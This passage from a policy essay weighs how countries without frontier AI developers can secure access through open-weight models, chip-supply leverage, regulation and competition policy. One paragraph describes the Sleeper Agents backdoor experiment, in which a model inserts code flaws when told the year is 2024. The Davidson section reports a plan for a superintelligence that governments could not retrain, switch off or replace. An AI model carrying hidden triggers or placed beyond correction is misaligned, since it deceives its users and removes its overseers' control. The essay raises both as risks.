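| Open-weight models run at home | Yes, but less each year if new releases stop | Only if people modify them |
| Access guarantees | They make a cut-off less likely but deepen dependence | No |
| Supply-chain leverage | Somewhat, for a few countries | No |
| Domestic regulation | It limits companies a little and governments hardly at all | Hardly |
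| Steerable models, local data and local tests | No | Yes, in values and languages |
| Competition policy in the US and China | It limits companies, not governments | Possibly |

### Running open-weight models at home

A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it as long as it has working chips, whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Running the model is fairly cheap. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at half a byte each, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s. A cluster of 32 would leave room for users' text and would cost about $840,000 a year at $3 per chip per hour. A hundred such clusters would cost less than half of what South Korea spends on chips for its three remaining teams.

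ORF Middle East considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American closed models. The Tony Blair Institute expects most of AI's value to come from using and adapting models rather than building the largest ones. If both are right, losing access to frontier models would do limited damage. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* points out that governments often haven't worked out which of their uses need those models.

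In hacking or financial trading, no fixed level of capability may be enough, because the level needed depends on the opponent's model. In the British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, far less often than the best closed models. A country that defended its networks with Kimi K3 alone could face attackers with much better tools.

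Woodward and Rogoyski say open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people assume. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and their makers may stop publishing them. If open models are seven months behind the frontier when releases stop, a country that relies on them will be 19 months behind a year later. Chatham House therefore says relying on DeepSeek or Meta's Llama could be another form of dependence. ORF Middle East recommends planning how to switch models, for example by writing a tax office's software so that it works with several of them.

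Open-weight models also reflect their makers' choices, though users can change some of them. In 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. Hidden behaviour is harder to remove because users don't know what to look for. In a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A ministry that downloads a foreign model may not detect similar behaviour.

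### Bargaining for access

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that American developers may favour American and trusted customers to limit distillation and misuse, and because computing power is scarce. By late May 2026, a few American firms already had a two-month head start with Mythos. The executive order on frontier models also gave the US government exclusive access to new ones for up to 30 days before public release.

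American developers are short of sites and electricity, so Leicht proposes that other countries host American-owned data centres in return for guaranteed access to the developers' models. If Washington broke the deal, it would risk losing computing power that American companies had already paid for.

How much protection this gives depends on the size of the data centre. A 300-megawatt site would have equalled about 1 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, but 16 percent of OpenAI's. The host would therefore have some influence over a company like OpenAI but very little over the US government. The June directive showed that the government can override a company's promises, so a guarantee would have to bind the government as well.

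Countries with American military bases or important exports may be able to bargain without hosting anything. AI Frontiers adds that if the great powers treat AI mainly as a military technology, their partners will also have to be trustworthy, with hardened data centres, strictly enforced export controls and well-protected model weights.

Chatham House thinks aligning with one superpower can be the most rational choice for a country with serious security threats or little technical capacity. Aligning is quick and avoids most of the cost of innovation. But the country has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to accept the superpower's standards and values.

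The competition economist Cristina Caffarra objects more strongly. *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that tying European industry to American developers would deepen those developers' hold over it. Caffarra also rejects the premise that Europe will be finished within five years without frontier models. If that premise is wrong, Europe would be giving up a lot, in permits, cheap energy and tax breaks for American data centres, for access to models it could manage without.

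### Leverage from the supply chain

The Dutch firm ASML seems the most likely company to give a middle power leverage, because it has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography (chip-printing) machines. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this by interviewing former American and Dutch officials about their negotiations from 2022 to 2024. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China an older type of machine, which can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation.

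The Dutch initially seemed to have some leverage. Washington restricted its own companies first, in October 2022, and a senior official called this a "down payment". The two governments reached a deal in January 2023, but ASML kept shipping machines to China for another year. China's share of ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023.

The interviews suggest that fear of Dutch retaliation did not restrain the United States. None of the former American officials said it had delayed tougher rules. They had held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences for some of the shipments after American officials complained. In October 2023 the United States also claimed authority over less advanced Dutch machines that contained any American parts.

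ASML itself depends on the United States. It makes its most advanced machines under an American licence, and their light source comes from San Diego. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if three conditions hold:

1. The leading power cannot easily replace what the middle power supplies.
2. Losing it would cost the leading power more than the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, including in finance or defence, for long enough to matter.

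The Netherlands meets the first condition but probably not the other two. The evidence is a single case reconstructed from interviews, and the dispute was about sales to China, not access to AI. The Dutch never seriously threatened to cut off the United States, so nobody knows how Washington would have responded. AI companies' growing need for chips may have strengthened the Dutch position since then.

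South Korea is in a similar position with memory chips, because the one leading American supplier could not quickly replace the two Korean ones. But South Korea relies on American military protection. It would have more leverage if it acted with the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, where Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines, because the United States would find it harder to punish all four countries than one.

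Supply-chain threats also work slowly. The US government can cut off access to a model within hours, while a halt to new lithography machines would reduce the supply of chips only gradually. ASML could cause damage sooner by withdrawing the engineers who maintain its machines, but this would probably hurt the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC before it hurt OpenAI.

A country can also destroy a chokepoint by using it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on chemical exports to South Korea. American officials likewise worried that their own rules might encourage allies to design machines without American parts.

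### Regulating from outside

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., August 2026) surveys places with no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It covers rules on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

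The gap is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions, six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. (The paper's abstract counts only the EU provision.) Ninety provisions allow companies to assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on the results.

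The survey recorded only what the texts require, so it may understate the force of some rules. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires tests of generative AI that its government buys, and repeats them after major updates. Any large customer could do the same without authority over the developer.

Rules in a large market sometimes change products everywhere. Many companies rebuilt their systems to comply with EU data-protection law and then found it cheaper to use the same systems elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether this will happen with AI. A developer could sell one model worldwide and write fuller documentation for European customers. But if the EU required changes to the model itself, maintaining a separate European version might cost more than changing the model for everyone.

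The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2 Thinking falls below that threshold, but the EU can also designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk.

Middle powers could also use their testing bodies as intermediaries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India could certify AI systems and mediate between great powers that cannot verify each other's AI. This would give the middle powers some influence over an agreement between the United States and China, provided both trusted the certifier.

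### Leicht's warning about the periphery

Leicht thinks middle powers are unlikely to constrain frontier developers through their own laws. As Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument, the EU's AI Act has suffered repeated delays, and the US government will not accept foreign limits on a technology it considers strategic. On this view, middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders.

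He also argues that pursuing sovereignty leads to increasing protectionism. A government that wants a national developer first tells public bodies to buy domestic models. When these lag behind, it puts up barriers to American ones. Local firms then have worse tools than their foreign competitors, much as if they paid more for energy, so they need protection too. Each step makes it more painful to reopen the economy. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries and later returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than other countries. Today's ageing middle powers would be growing more slowly than the AI leaders.

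The result would be relative decline. People on this "permanent periphery" might live better than they do now while their countries lost influence over everything outside their borders.

The argument is persuasive against broad protectionism but weaker against a modest national programme, because a government can train a model for its hospitals and still let its companies use Claude or Gemini. The argument also assumes that frontier models are much more useful to firms than slightly worse ones. If the difference hardly affects a firm's work, the firm loses little by using the worse model.

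*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that countries compete to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht suggests Danish-style labour rules, under which companies can dismiss workers easily but the state retrains those workers and pays them generous temporary benefits. He also advises countries to specialise in things that will remain scarce, such as manufacturing skill in Germany or biotech production in India. But in his introduction to an interview with Leicht, Reed warns that the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to rebuild such industries at home.

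### Four futures for the Netherlands

The value of each measure depends on how AI develops. In October 2026, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues described four possible futures, sorted by the speed of progress and the size of the frontier premium. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The positions of the other three in the table below are inferred from their names. The last column applies the framework to the Netherlands.

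| Future | Progress | Frontier premium | What the Netherlands would need most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Access to American models in return for ASML's cooperation |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rapid adoption, retraining and cyber defence |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A place among America's most trusted partners |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Companies and public services that use AI well |

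In Chokepoint World, Dutch banks and laboratories would fall behind quickly without the best models, and open-weight models would offer little protection. ASML would be more valuable than ever, but so would American control over access. The Dutch government would do better to agree terms with Washington early, ideally together with Germany, Japan and South Korea, than to make threats after being cut off.

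If progress were just as fast but cheap models kept up with the best ones, nobody could withhold much AI capability from the Netherlands. Criminals and foreign competitors would have powerful AI too, so the danger would come from disruption at home. Spending on retraining and computer security would help more than a promise of access to frontier models. ASML could still pay a good deal of tax, but the government would have less to bargain for.

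If progress were slow and the premium large, the Netherlands would have time to negotiate and Washington would have time to rank its partners. The Dutch would need to show that they could protect model weights and enforce export controls. The dispute over ASML's shipments to China in 2023 suggests that trust can weaken quickly.

Countries without frontier models would have the easiest time if AI progressed slowly and frontier models were only slightly better than the alternatives. A hospital in Utrecht could run a downloaded model for years without losing much, and strict Dutch or European rules would carry less risk because local alternatives would be nearly as good. Most of the money spent on a sovereign frontier model would be wasted.

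Winter-Levy and colleagues consider supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers. Dylan's evidence suggests that ASML alone may not provide that leverage. A sensible precaution for the Netherlands would be to keep investing in ASML's suppliers and engineers, maintain enough chips to run open models, and train officials who understand both. These measures would have some use in all four futures, which matters because the world could move from one to another.

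The framework covers politics in less detail. AI Frontiers points out that the United States might restrict its models while China sells cheap ones freely. Middle powers would then have to choose between paying more to stay near the frontier and aligning with China at a lower cost. A country that chose China could suffer if the restricted American models suddenly became important to its security.

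### The plan to turn to China

Tom Davidson of Forethought has proposed a plan for an extreme version of Chokepoint World. He assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence and that the United States could then dominate the world economically and militarily. He doesn't think middle powers should try to build their own frontier models.

In the first stage, middle powers would help the United States compete with China, but only in return for continued access to AI and new military technology. They would host data centres, adopt AI widely so that cutting them off would cost American companies money, and invest in those companies. If the United States refused them the access they needed for their security, they would turn to China, eventually threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of to the United States.

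Davidson thinks access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous, because AI needs factories, skilled workers and trusted brands to create value, and most of these are outside the United States. For example, if 60 percent of the gains from AI arose outside the United States and AI companies kept a fifth of them, people there would keep 48 percent of the total (0.6 × 0.8). The 60 percent and one-fifth shares are invented, and people outside the United States would keep much less if American AI companies also controlled the factories.

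The second stage is a fallback in case the United States pulls too far ahead. Middle powers would demand that superintelligence refuse to help either great power crush them. This refusal would be binding only if the US government could not retrain the AI, switch it off or replace it. Davidson accepts that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, which might seem insane to Americans. This arrangement would also be very hard to verify, because inspectors would have to judge who would win a conflict between the AI and the people trying to overrule it.

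The threat to turn to China has several practical weaknesses. Dylan's findings suggest that the United States could retaliate effectively against the Netherlands long before Chinese factories benefited. China's models trail America's, and Beijing may restrict foreign access too. Japan and South Korea would also have to risk losing American protection by supplying better chips to their most powerful neighbour.

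Davidson also suggests that middle powers might eventually demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This would give the United States a reason to keep its promise of access, but a false alarm could start a war.

He acknowledges other dangers. A greater number of powerful states could mean more wars, faster racing and less control over biological weapons, and alerting middle powers to superintelligence could bring it sooner. On the other hand, middle powers could press for a pause, and the world would not depend on one country's political system. Anyone who thinks loss of control is the main danger has good reason to reject the plan if it speeds up the race, since a fair share of the benefits would matter little after a catastrophe.

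A milder version, in which a country keeps its software compatible with Chinese models but doesn't send China lithography machines, would avoid much of this risk. The country would still have an alternative to American models, which would limit what the US government could demand.

### Making existing models more varied

Countries that mainly object to how models answer may not need a new developer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to build more than one point of view into a model. Suppose someone asks whether adult children must support their parents:

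- An "Overton" model sets out the range of reasonable answers.
- A "steerable" model answers from a perspective that the user chooses, such as that of a particular religion.
- A "distributional" model matches a population's opinions. If 70 percent of Indonesians say yes, it says yes 70 percent of the time.

Each suits a different use. A student may want the whole range of views, a religious school may want a particular perspective, and a researcher simulating a survey needs the right proportions. A distributional model would be a poor adviser, because its answer would depend partly on chance.

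A simple instruction may not be enough to steer a model. In Haslett and colleagues' tests, telling models that they were Chinese hardly moved their moral judgements away from American ones. Developers probably need to train models on examples of different perspectives.

Hiring raters in more countries may not be enough to make a model reflect a wider range of views. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that preferences varied much more among people in five countries than answers did among 21 leading models. If raters choose between two answers that express nearly the same values, their choice can't train the model toward a different view. Developers have to make the candidate answers more varied before they collect the ratings.

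Local-language work is another inexpensive option. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) warns that imported models could under-represent Indigenous languages and describe Latin American politics in foreign categories. Schools and news organisations that rely on these models could gradually adopt the same framing. At $5 per comparison between two answers, collecting 10,000 comparisons in Quechua would cost $50,000, far less than training a model.

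Developers already compete for high test scores, so public tests could give them a reason to use such data. Native speakers would have to write the questions, because translated ones can miss local history and manners. A good test would check answers to political and practical questions as well as grammar.

These measures can widen the range of values and languages that AI models represent without adding another frontier competitor. They do not reduce dependence on American and Chinese models, and may increase it by making those models more attractive. A government could publish its data on terms that also let local developers use it. The company behind a model would still decide which perspectives users could choose, unless it published the weights.

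### Competition policy in the two countries

Competition authorities can stop large companies from shutting out smaller ones. In September 2025 a US court barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app. In 2021 China fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for preventing merchants from selling on rival platforms. Similar action could stop cloud companies from keeping new AI developers from getting the chips, data or customers they need.

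Breaking up AI companies would do little to reduce the power of states. If an American court split Google's computing power equally between two companies, the concentration index for owners of AI compute would fall from about 1,200 to 900. The index for countries would stay at 5,900, and the US government could still cut off both companies' foreign customers.

The effect on variety depends on the market. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four possibilities, based on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital a developer needs:

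| | Low capital needs | High capital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable models | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI |
| Distinct models | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |

Competition policy is least needed in the Generic AI market, where many companies can make similar models cheaply. In Brent Crude AI, a few giants sell much the same product, so preventing collusion would lower prices but add few new ideas. Competition policy could increase variety most in Specialized Frontiers, by stopping the giants from buying every promising developer with an unusual method. In Big AI, breaking up a giant might leave no part with enough money to build the next large model, and could also intensify the race.

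Competition authorities in other countries can investigate how American and Chinese AI companies affect local markets. Schwab and colleagues found that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was the only one in their survey that had committed to monitoring risks from AI partnerships. These authorities can restrict exclusive contracts or mergers that affect local customers, but they would struggle to break up a company based in California or Hangzhou. The American and Chinese governments have the power to do that, but each wants its companies to beat the other's.
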